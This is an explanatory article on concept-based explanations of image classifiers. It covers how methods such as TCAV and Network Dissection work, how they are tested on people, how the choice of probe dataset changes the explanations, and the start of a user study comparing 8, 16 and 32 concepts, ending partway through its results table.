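# Concept-based explanations and the number of concepts people can use

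## What concept-based explanations are and how they are tested on people

A concept-based explanation uses concepts to explain a machine-learning model's output or the behaviour of one of its components. A concept is a property that people can understand, such as an object (a bed), a part (a wheel), a colour or a texture. The classic methods explain image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a photo to one class from a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "golf course". The network computes the class from the photo's pixels through layers of numbers that mean nothing to a person, and concept-based explanations are an attempt to describe this computation in ordinary words.

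Researchers usually produce a concept-based explanation by running a trained model on a probe dataset, a set of images that people have labeled with the concepts that appear in them. They then look for patterns that link the labels to the model's outputs or internal values. The probe dataset is typically different from the model's training data, and changing the probe dataset can change the explanation of the same model.

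### A worked example

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, show an explanation of why a scene classifier labelled a photo "bedroom". It lists 37 concepts, each with a weight, from bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5), sky (+1.3) and sofa (−1.3) down to spotlight and flower (−0.1 each). Twenty-three of the weights are negative, meaning that those concepts count against "bedroom". The negative weight for sofa makes sense, since a sofa suggests a living room, but the positive weight for sky is harder to explain.

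The arithmetic behind the list is simple, and a shorter example, which the same researchers wrote for the participants in their user study, contains all of it. The explanation for "golf course" is:

score = 3.71 + 2.61 × grass + 1.85 × sky + 1.03 × person − 0.87 × road − 1.75 × wall − 1.94 × building

Each concept takes the value 1 if it is present in the photo and 0 if it is absent. The 3.71 is a constant that balances the scores of the different classes against each other. One photo contains grass and sky but none of the other four concepts, so its score is 3.71 + 2.61 + 1.85 = 8.17. Another contains a building, sky, a person and a road, but no grass or wall, so its score is 3.71 − 1.94 + 1.85 + 1.03 − 0.87 = 3.78.

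A score of 3.78 means little until it is compared with the other classes' scores for the same photo. The explanation for "street" has its own constant, 1.04. Adding 2.11, 2.06, 1.50 and −0.88 for the concepts in the second photo gives 5.83, which is higher than 3.78, so the explanation points to "street".

The explanation computes these scores, including the 5.83. The classifier does not, and it may output a different class from "street" for that photo. Explanation correctness is the share of the model's outputs for which the explanation gives the highest score to the class the model chose. It can be low even when the formula is short and easy to read.

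### Five ways of producing the explanation

The bedroom and golf-course formulas come from the plainest method, a sparse logistic regression. For each class, the researcher fits a formula that predicts the model's output from the concept labels alone:

P(model outputs the class) = σ(b + w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ)

The c's are the zeros and ones for the concepts, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure minimises the prediction error plus an L1 penalty, which is proportional to |w₁| + … + |wₙ| and pushes many weights to exactly zero. "Sparse" means that few weights are nonzero, and a heavier penalty leaves fewer concepts in the explanation. The regression uses only the concept labels and the network's outputs, so a concept can get a large weight merely because it often appears alongside whatever the network responds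 to. That alone may be why sky appears in the explanation for the bedroom.

Network Dissection, the method of Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, does look inside, and attaches concept names to single units of the network. A unit in a convolutional layer (the kind that scans an image for local patterns) produces a map of how strongly it responds at each place in the picture. The method runs every image of a probe dataset called Broden through the network, keeps the top 0.5% of each unit's responses, and turns these into a mask M of highlighted regions. It then compares M with the mask L that human annotators drew for a concept:

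IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

This is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the dataset. A unit whose IoU for a concept exceeds 0.04 counts as a detector of it, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the unit's label. This threshold is low, since an overlap of 5% exceeds it. A more basic limit is that the method can only use concepts in Broden, so it cannot name a unit that responds to a concept Broden lacks, even if people could easily name it.

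With concept activation vectors the analyst chooses the concept first and then asks whether the model is sensitive to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use stripes and zebras. The analyst collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, records the network's internal values for both at some layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, the direction in which internal values become more "striped". For a photo x of a zebra, the sensitivity of the zebra score h to stripes is the directional derivative

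S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the internal values at that layer. S(x) is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The final figure, the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), is the fraction of zebra photos with a positive S(x). Any set of photos yields some vector, even a random set, so Kim and colleagues refit it, typically 500 times, against fresh random photos and keep the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. The score ignores the size of the effect: a concept that nudges every zebra photo very slightly gets a 1.

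Interpretable Basis Decomposition, from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, takes apart the network's last step. In many classifiers that step multiplies the final internal values a by a weight vector w for each class and adds a constant b. The method first learns a vector q for every concept in the probe dataset and then rewrites the class vector as a sum of concept vectors:

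w = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r

The method adds concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the smallest remainder r, called the residual. It allows only positive coefficients s, because "contains a hedge" is easier to understand than "lacks a sofa". Multiplying through by a splits the score for a given photo into contributions from each concept, the residual, and the constant. For a photo the network classified as "topiary garden", hedge contributed 21%, palm 7.6%, tail 6.6%, and sheep 4.5%, while 46% stayed in the residual. An advantage of the method is that it measures how much it fails to explain. For ResNet50, a standard network, and a dictionary of 660 concepts, the residual averaged 65.9%.

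A concept bottleneck model needs no separate explanation step, since the concepts are part of the model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

y = f(g(x))

where g turns the input x into a list of concept values and f computes the output y from that list and nothing else. In their medical example x is a knee x-ray, g estimates ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and f turns these into a grade of arthritis severity. In the other example g estimates 112 attributes of a bird and f names one of 200 species. Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the final answer. The researcher can fit g and f independently, or fit g first and then f on g's estimates, or fit both at once by minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ sets how strictly the model must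 keep to the human labels.

The constraint did not increase error on x-rays, where the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 grades against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On birds the error rate was slightly higher, at 19.9% against 17.5%. The constraint also makes interventions possible. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that value, and f recomputes the grade. An intervention changes a number in the model, not the knee, so it shows only how the model behaves. It also assumes that what g labels "bone spur" is what the radiologist means by the term, which depends on how accurately g predicts that concept.

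### Attribution maps and example images

Concept-based explanations compete with two older, simpler kinds. One is the attribution map, or saliency map, a heatmap of the input regions that most influenced an output. One common way to compute it is to take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. TCAV similarly takes the derivative of the class score, but along a concept's direction. An attribution map covers only one image. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat photos, where the ears are highlighted more in one than in the other. Anyone who wants to know how much ears matter to "cat" in general has to look through the photos one by one and form a judgement. The map also doesn't show which feature of a highlighted region mattered. A bright patch over a bed could reflect the bed's shape, the pattern on the cover or the colour of the pillows.

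An example-based explanation is a set of inputs that the model assigns to a class, shown without comment. Ramaswamy and colleagues used ten photos per scene. Such an explanation needs no concept labels, and it can't misrepresent the model as a fitted formula can, because the model did assign each photo to that class. Viewers have to work out for themselves what the photos have in common, and they may get it wrong.

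Concept-based explanations are meant to describe a whole class in words, but somebody has to label the concepts, and the description may be false. They also overlap with heatmap explanations, since Interpretable Basis Decomposition supplies a separate heatmap for each concept it names.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

The most direct way to check whether an explanation conveys anything about a model is to ask people to predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) called this test forward simulation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. It is also called forward prediction or simulatability. A participant sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a street for a golf course, the correct response is "golf course". In a variant called counterfactual simulation,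 as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it, the participant sees the input, the output and the explanation, and then predicts the model's output for an altered input.

The test is easy to spoil because some explanations give the output away and, where a model is usually right, participants can do well by recognising the scene and ignoring the explanation. To address the second problem, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) balanced its test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead hid the class names, so participants chose between "Scene A" and "Scene D" and could not answer by naming what they saw.

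A score on such a test is meaningful only when compared with the chance level, the accuracy expected from blind guessing. Chance is 50% for two equally frequent classes and 25% for a choice among four scenes. Studies report averages over many people because individual scores vary widely around the chance level. On ten four-way questions, for example, about one in thirteen people guessing blindly will get five or more right.

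Beating chance is still weak evidence that an explanation helps, because people may be able to predict many of a model's outputs without one. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reproduces figures from Hase and Bansal's study, in which participants with no explanation correctly predicted 70.7% of the model's outputs. Those with LIME, an attribution method that assigns a weight to each input feature, reached 81.9%, and those with Anchors, which states a rule sufficient for the output, reached 75.8%. LIME therefore added about 11 points. Anchors added about 5, which is less than the margin of error on either of the two scores being compared (±8.5 and ±6.9) and so may be noise.

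Researchers can show each participant one kind of explanation and compare groups (a between-subjects design), or show each participant every kind (a within-subjects design). A within-subjects design needs fewer participants because it compares each person's results across explanations, so differences between quick and slow people don't affect the comparison. But people may tire, and what they learn from one explanation may carry over to the next, so researchers have to vary the order. A between-subjects design avoids this carry-over.

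*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such between-subjects study. It showed 200 people curves overlaid with a heatmap and asked them which of two classes a simulated AI would assign. Participants were split into groups of about 50, and each group saw heatmaps of a different accuracy. With groups of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points and could easily miss anything smaller. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. When the heatmap marked exactly the stretch that decided the class, they averaged 69%, against a chance level of 50%, but some people predicted very well while others stayed close to guessing. So not everyone could use even an attribution map that was correct by construction, and in most real applications nobody knows whether the map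 is correct.

Predicting a model's output is different from deciding the task correctly. In a decision study, participants see the model's output and the explanation, then give their own answer, such as whether a case of arthritis is severe. Researchers count the correct answers or check how often participants follow the model when it is wrong. A person could foresee every one of the model's mistakes without knowing the right answer, or decide well while ignoring the model. Baer and colleagues consider forward prediction a minimal requirement because an explanation that fails to support it under controlled conditions is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. That is plausible, though success at prediction does not guarantee better decisions.

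Liking an explanation is a third outcome, and the easiest to measure. Zhou and colleagues showed online raters two explanations of the same prediction side by side, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and asked which robot was more reasonable. On average the raters favoured Interpretable Basis Decomposition over attribution maps and over labels from Network Dissection. This result shows which explanations the raters preferred, but not whether they could have predicted the network's next output. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings of the explanations were associated with their prediction accuracy only in the group whose heatmaps were fully correct. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) warns that both simplified tasks and ratings can mislead.

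### How often researchers run such tests

Most papers on explainable AI contain no test on people of any kind. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a research librarian to collect 18,254 papers on the subject. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested human testing. The team read those, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had evaluated an explanation with human participants, or 0.7% of the whole collection. (A news page from their employer, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives the number as 126; the paper's own tables have 128.)

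The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for words like "human" or "user" directly before words like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". Because "study" was not on the list, the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%. Yet they cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had tested with users. Suh and colleagues' collection is broader and includes much applied work, so both figures could be roughly right for their own collections. By either figure, a large majority of papers did not test with users.

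The existing tests vary in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and in many, participants answered little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the explanation explainable.

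## How the choice of labelled images changes the explanation

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether explanations of the same model change with the probe dataset, the labelled images used to examine it. Their model was a ResNet18, a standard network, which assigns each photo to one of 365 kinds of scene. They explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both of which come from the Broden collection and have labels for objects and parts. The explanations often differed a great deal, even though the network was the same. Because a probe dataset is only a tool for examining a model, two reasonable ones ought to give similar explanations.

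### One classifier, two explanations

The sparse regression described earlier gave these concepts the largest weights for four of the scenes:

| Model's output | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
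| legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

The ADE20k list for the hockey arena roughly matches what a person would guess, while nothing in the Pascal list suggests hockey. Missing labels can't fully account for this, because Pascal has a label for grandstands, and that concept appears in the Pascal explanation for "car showroom".

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. An L1 penalty keeps few concepts, and when several tend to appear together, which ones it keeps is more or less arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) discusses this known weakness in the context of language models. Lamps, blinds and bedclothes all appear in bedrooms, so two random halves of ADE20k might also give different bedroom lists. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference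 comes from switching datasets.

They also used Network Dissection to label single units (neurons) of the network. With each dataset, 123 neurons in the penultimate layer passed the threshold of 0.04 for some concept. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The main text gives the number of neurons with very different labels as 60, or 49%, but the appendix lists 69, or 56%, by number. Neither gives a rule for what counts as very different. The appendix includes two neurons labelled "car" with one dataset and "bus" with the other, but treats "sea" and "water" as a match, so a reader using a stricter or looser standard could easily get a different total.

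A neuron that responds to both pool tables and horses could get either label without any error in the method. To check for this, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored both labels on both datasets and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the threshold for both. They conclude that such neurons are not the reason for the disagreement. This check is limited because the two datasets use different names for some objects. For 18 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane" or "train", and that label always scores exactly zero on ADE20k, where the corresponding names are "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". The zeros probably occur because ADE20k lacks the Pascal names, so they are little evidence of how the neurons respond to the objects themselves. The labels also differ in strength. Neuron 257 is labelled "bus" on Pascal with a score of 0.279 and "tent" on ADE20k with a score of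 0.042, which barely passes the threshold.

### Vectors for the same concept that point in different directions

The third comparison used concept activation vectors. Ramaswamy and colleagues took 32 concepts reasonably common in both datasets and fitted a vector for each concept on each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. AUC is the probability that a vector ranks a random photo containing the concept above a random photo without it.

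The two vectors for a concept nevertheless had little in common. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, had a mean of 0.087 across the full list of 32 values. The paper's table gives the same mean, but its text gives an average of 0.078, which is apparently the median, since the 32 values have a median of 0.078.

Both figures are close to what unrelated vectors would give. The network's penultimate layer has 512 values, and the cosine of two random directions in 512 dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. A mean of 0.087 over 32 concepts is still far above chance, since the mean of 32 random cosines would have a standard deviation of only 0.008. But 18 of the 32 individual concepts are within two standard deviations (of a single cosine) of zero. For "ceiling" (0.267) and "person" (0.253),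 the vectors from the two datasets clearly have something in common. The two "sofa" vectors have a cosine of −0.009, even though both detect sofas with an AUC above 91%.

A low cosine between the two sofa vectors does not necessarily mean that they detect different things. Suppose a network has two internal values that always rise and fall together, and both are high when a photo contains a sofa. A vector that uses only the first value, (1, 0), is at right angles to one that uses only the second, (0, 1), but they classify every photo identically. Real networks have many correlated values, so two vectors can have a low cosine and still agree well. The direct test is to fit a vector on ADE20k and measure how well it finds sofas in Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report this; they compute each AUC on the dataset used to fit the vector.

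Even if two vectors transfer perfectly, they can give different TCAV scores, because the score depends on the vector's direction. In the same toy network, suppose the class score for "living room" depends only on the first value. A small step along (1, 0) raises the class score, while a small step along (0, 1) leaves it unchanged, so TCAV would suggest that sofas matter to the class only if it used the first vector. The low cosines are therefore a reason for concern about TCAV, though the audit compared the vectors and not their TCAV scores.

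High cosines are possible when the data stay fixed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted the same kind of linear classifier, on the same statements, to a language model and to 30 fine-tuned variants of it. The variants' vectors had cosines of about 0.97 with the original model's vector. The study used a different kind of model and task, so its result can't replace the missing comparison between two halves of one image dataset.

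### Why the datasets disagree

One reason the explanation changes is that a concept can appear more often in one dataset than in another. Dogs are in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Giving "dog" a weight therefore improves a regression's fit on ADE20k by almost nothing, whatever the network does with dogs. On Pascal it can improve the fit a lot, if the network happens to call photos of dogs in long grass "cornfield". Frequency doesn't explain everything, since chairs are about as common in ADE20k (16.7% of images) as in Pascal (13.5%), yet the two chair vectors have a cosine of just 0.034.

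Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the two datasets contain different kinds of photos of the same scene. Pascal's bedroom photos tend to show a person or an animal on a bed with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. An explanation fitted to close-ups of beds can't give much weight to lamps or blinds that are outside the frame.

They then tried to measure the most that each probe dataset could capture of the network's behaviour. They kept the network's internal values but replaced its last layer with a new one, trained to reproduce the original outputs on the probe images. The new layer matched 63.7% of the outputs on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. The same procedure gave 89.3% for a concept bottleneck model for birds, where the probe photos resemble the training photos. Concept labels carry less information than the network's internal values, so the researchers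 treat these figures as strict upper bounds on what any concept-based explanation could reproduce.

"Strict" is too strong. The network's original last layer has the same form as the new layer and, by definition, reproduces the network's outputs perfectly on every photo, so a perfect solution existed each time and the training failed to find it. One likely reason is a shortage of examples. Before any images are set aside for testing, Pascal has about 28 for each of the 365 scene classes, and ADE20k about 54. The ranking of the two datasets could therefore reflect size as much as similarity to the training data. The bird result doesn't separate these two explanations, since it involves a different model and task. The test does show that 10,000 or 20,000 photos of the wrong kind are too few to determine how this network sorts scenes, even with access to its internal values. A regression that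 uses only concept labels is unlikely to do better, though this has not been proved impossible.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. They admit that this is hard to do because few large datasets have concept labels.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

The probe dataset also determines which concepts are available, and some of them are hard for a network to recognise. Explaining "bedroom" in terms of beds suggests that the network detects a bed and uses it to recognise the bedroom. This explanation is less convincing if beds are harder for networks to recognise than bedrooms.

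Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier for each concept on the internal values of a ResNet18 that had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos. They compared the results with how well the explained models recognised their own classes. The measure was normalised average precision. Precision is the share of a detector's positive calls that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the concept is:

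precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of photos that contain the concept, R is the share of those that the detector flags, and F is the share of the other photos that it flags by mistake. Normalising means using the same π in the formula for every concept and class. Average precision then averages the result over all settings of the detector, from cautious to liberal. The researchers used π = 1/365 for scenes and 1/200 for birds.

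| Data | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes (Broden concepts, Places365 classes) | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds (CUB concepts and species) | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The figures for concepts are much lower than the AUCs of around 90% for the 32 common concepts, partly because Broden has many rarer concepts and partly because the formula uses a fixed frequency. A detector that flags 80% of photos with chairs and 5% of photos without them would have a precision of 76% at the actual frequency of chairs in ADE20k (16.7%), but only 4% at a frequency of 1/365. The fixed frequency makes the comparison with classes fair, but the 7.6% figure does not show that the detectors are nearly useless in practice.

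A more serious objection is that the class figures come from models trained specifically to recognise those classes, whereas the concept figures come from a single linear layer on top of a general-purpose network. For scenes, the researchers also tried the internal values of a network trained on Places365 and saw no significant difference, which answers much of this objection. They report no such check for birds, where the gap is largest.

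They also checked whether the concepts used in explanations are the easier ones to learn. For ten scenes, they took the five concepts that Interpretable Basis Decomposition weighted most heavily. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself, and by the published scores, 36 of the 50 concepts were. "Bathroom" scores 43.3%, and all five of its concepts score lower: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%. The easiest concept for a scene isn't always a sensible one, either. For "art gallery" it is binder, and for "indoor store" it is shanties.

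A concept that is harder to learn than a class can still help to explain it. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that it can't, and that learnability is a necessary condition for a correct explanation, but several unreliable clues can add up to a reliable answer. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. A network could recognise bathrooms from faint evidence of a toilet, tiles and a mirror, even if it recognises each of them poorly. It might also recognise toilets well in typical bathroom photos but miss half-hidden ones elsewhere, which would lower the concept's score without making it irrelevant to the class.

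Low learnability is still a good reason to be suspicious, particularly of a concept such as doorframe, which scores 2.8% and appears in the explanation for "kitchen". To find out whether the network uses it, someone would have to change the doorframe in the photo and see whether the output changes. The researchers suggest generating images with and without a concept. The concept bottleneck models of birds use their concept estimates by design, so the question for them is whether those estimates represent the concepts named in their labels.

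### Separating the dataset from the luck of the draw

Later work adds some of the controls that the 2022 audit lacked. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured how often a neuron keeps its label when the probe dataset changes only by chance. They drew 100 datasets from one original by sampling images with replacement, and labelled each neuron once on each dataset. They tested Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, which replaces human labels with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. The table gives the average share of runs in which a neuron received its most common label.

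| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base (a newer convolutional network) | 27.8% | 53.7% |

Automatic labelling does not remove the problem, and newer networks can be better or much worse than old ones. On ConvNeXt, it took about seven different names per neuron to cover 90% of Network Dissection's runs. These figures count every change of name, even between near-synonyms, so they somewhat exaggerate how unstable the meanings are. On the other hand, resampling one dataset can't introduce a new kind of photo. The labels on a ResNet-50 were fairly stable under resampling, so chance alone is less likely to have relabelled half the neurons in the earlier audit, though the two studies used different networks.

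Yan and colleagues also derive how much data a stable label needs. For IoU, Network Dissection's overlap score, the estimation error for a given concept stays, with probability 1 − δ, below

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where n counts only the images in which the neuron responds strongly or the concept is present. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.043, slightly more than the 0.04 that Network Dissection requires for a label. The formula counts whole images while Network Dissection counts pixels, and the bound is a worst case, so it does not carry over exactly. It does explain why a large dataset may be little help with rare concepts: photos with neither the concept nor a response add nothing to n. The guarantee also assumes that the probe images come from the population of interest, so it says nothing about a move from ADE20k to Pascal.

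Concept activation vectors vary partly because of the random photos used as the contrast. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random photos, and confirmed this on images, text and tables. Even when more photos make the vector steadier, the TCAV score may remain unsteady, because a sensitivity close to zero can switch sign after a tiny change in the vector, and each switch counts in full. Averaging the score over several independent runs helps, as Kim and colleagues recommended. *α-TCAV* (2026) also warns that stable vectors need not give stable scores.

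The contrast images affect what a vector means as well as how much it varies. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied a network that detects melanoma and fitted vectors for clinical concepts such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as the contrast, the vectors separated the concepts poorly, with 50–65% accuracy. With images that doctors had labelled as lacking the relevant structure, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vector for regular blood vessels was now most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels. The researchers suspect that because the two vectors shared a contrast set, both had partly come to mean "has visible vessels". They concluded that neither set of vectors could support meaningful TCAV scores.

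In the same paper, Nicolson and colleagues measured "consistency" across the layers of one network, not across datasets. On an ImageNet classifier, they scored how far the layers agreed on whether a concept counted for or against a class, from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. The average was 0.868, but 14% of the scores were 0.5 or less, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers differed from the majority. An analyst who changes the probe dataset and the layer together can't tell which change caused a new result.

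### A repeat of the comparison with automatic labels

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, also used ADE20k and Pascal, with another ResNet18 scene classifier. They covered 50 scenes and about 730 concepts. Several methods got their concepts from CLIP, which needs only the concept's name. The methods produce weights on different scales, so the researchers converted each explanation to a ranking, with positions from 0 to 1, and measured how far a concept moved in the ranking on average when the dataset changed.

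Concepts moved in the ranking by 0.41 with both TCAV and a sparse regression on human labels, and by 0.32 and 0.33 with two CLIP-based methods. Two random rankings would differ by 0.33 on average over all concepts. The published figures, however, cover only concepts with some importance, for which a random ranking would probably differ by more. On this measure, the established methods kept little of the ranking.

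The researchers' own method, U-ACE, moved concepts by 0.19. It estimates how uncertain each concept's presence is and shrinks the weights of uncertain concepts towards zero. A concept that hardly occurs in the probe dataset therefore gets almost no weight, whereas an ordinary regression might give it a large weight by chance. This is a sensible way to handle the dog in the cornfield, and it roughly halves the shift. A stable explanation can still be wrong, since a method that gave every concept zero weight would be perfectly stable. But in a separate test on an object classifier, U-ACE ranked a known misleading feature among its top 50 concepts for 36 of 40 classes, compared with 31 and 29 for the two CLIP-based alternatives. This suggests that its stability doesn't come merely from discarding important concepts.

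### The same effect in language models

The best-known demonstration outside vision predates the image audit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, an early language model. They did this separately for four collections of text: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia passages, and online novels. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs, those from one Wikipedia set described dated historical events, and those from the novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. An analyst who saw only one collection would have been confident in a simple interpretation of the neuron.

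Annotators then looked at groups of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the groups from neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen groups. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Both annotators also saw a pattern in 82% of the groups from random directions in the network's internal space. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that the network has a dedicated detector for it.

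Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, and that nearby sentences in that space tend to be about similar things. The top ten sentences in any direction therefore come from one small neighbourhood at the edge of the collection's region and share a topic, and this neighbourhood differs between collections. Annotators' readiness to see patterns adds to the effect. Some directions did keep a meaning across all the collections. In the novels, 27.0% of the tested pairs of a neuron and a word showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased. Only about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four collections, though this is still far more than expected by chance.

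A broader probe dataset may reduce the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for neurons that predict one particular next word. It examined them with a corpus assembled from many sources, but acknowledges that a neuron could still respond most strongly to one kind of text. The problem still appears in BERT, where *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found that some neurons became more active with longer words in texts written by one language model, and less active with longer words in texts written by another.

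### Whether the difference matters to people

Nobody appears to have given people explanations of the same model built from different probe datasets and then measured how well those people predicted the model's outputs. The human experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the number of concepts, and Piratla and colleagues ran no user study. The annotators in the BERT study came closest, since they saw material from four datasets, but they described patterns and did not predict outputs.

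The choice of dataset may affect people's predictions more for some scenes than for others. Someone given only "plaything" and "road" will probably struggle to predict "hockey arena" for a photo of an ice rink. For "bedroom", both lists begin with "bed", so people might do equally well with either. A fair experiment would have to test each group on photos from both datasets, because an explanation may work on photos like those used to produce it and fail on others.

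## An experiment with 8, 16 and 32 concepts

The paper in which Ramaswamy and colleagues compared ADE20k with Pascal also contains an experiment on people. They gave people explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or example images and no concepts, and measured how well each group could work out the output of a scene classifier. Other researchers still quote the paper's limit of 32 concepts per explanation. The first results were released in 2022 and the final version was published in 2023.

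The researchers had reason to doubt that people could handle concept sets as large as those then in use. Network Dissection took its names from all 1,197 concepts in Broden, Interpretable Basis Decomposition drew on 660, and the concept bottleneck model for birds used 112. These totals are hard to compare with the experiment's maximum of 32, because a method can draw on a large set and show people very little of it. Network Dissection picks one name for each unit, so nobody has to read the other 1,196. Interpretable Basis Decomposition explains "topiary garden" with only hedge, palm, tail and sheep. But the bird model computes its output from all 112 concept estimates, so anyone checking the calculation has to look at all of them.

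### The task

The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. All were in the United States, had completed more than 1,000 jobs, and had an approval rate of at least 98%. On a five-point scale of experience with machine learning, they averaged 2.5, between having heard of a few ideas and knowing the basics. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. The groups with 8 concepts, 16 concepts and example images had 25 people each, and the group with 32 concepts had 50.

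In the concept groups, each participant saw a photo, a list of concepts with tick boxes, and four scenes with names such as "Scene A" and "Scene B", each with a formula like the one for "golf course". They ticked every concept that seemed to be in the photo, and after each tick the interface added up the weights and updated the four scores. They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. Participants in the group with example images saw ten photos that the model had assigned to each scene, and chose the scene that best fitted the new photo.

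The four unnamed options follow the design of *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework from the same laboratory for testing explanations on people.

A practice example from the study, with 11 concepts, shows how much can depend on one tick. With "wall" and "person" ticked, the scores are:

- Scene 1: 3.54 + 1.25 + 0.02 = 4.81
- Scene 2: 2.43 + 0.42 = 2.85
- Scene 3: 3.07 + 1.37 + 2.02 = 6.46
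- Scene 4: −1.81 + 1.38 + 0.00 = −0.43

Scene 3 is ahead. Ticking "floor" as well adds 1.63 to Scene 1's score and subtracts 2.24 from Scene 3's, so Scene 1 then leads by 6.44 to 4.22. A participant who overlooks the floor therefore gets a different answer.

The longest version had a single tick list of 32 concepts for all four scenes, and each formula used only some of them. In one screen that Ramaswamy and colleagues reproduce, the formula for Scene D contains 19 of the 32. The bedroom explanation at the start of their paper uses 37 concepts for one class, more than any formula the participants could have seen.

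Ramaswamy and colleagues prepared five sets of ten photos. Half of each set showed shops, markets, towns and commercial buildings, and the other half showed homes or hotels. Five people in each group worked through each set, except in the group with 32 concepts, for whom the researchers said ten photos made the study "too long and overwhelming". Those participants each saw only five photos, all from one half of a set, so the researchers recruited twice as many of them. Each group therefore gave 250 answers about the same photos.

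The researchers used only photos for which the formulas, applied to the dataset's own concept labels, gave the highest score to the scene that the model had chosen. A participant who ticked exactly the labelled concepts would therefore always see that scene score highest.

### The results

| Explanation | People | Photos each | Median time per photo | Concept recall | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
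| 8 concepts | 25 | 10 | 17.4 s | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 64.8% ± 23.9 |
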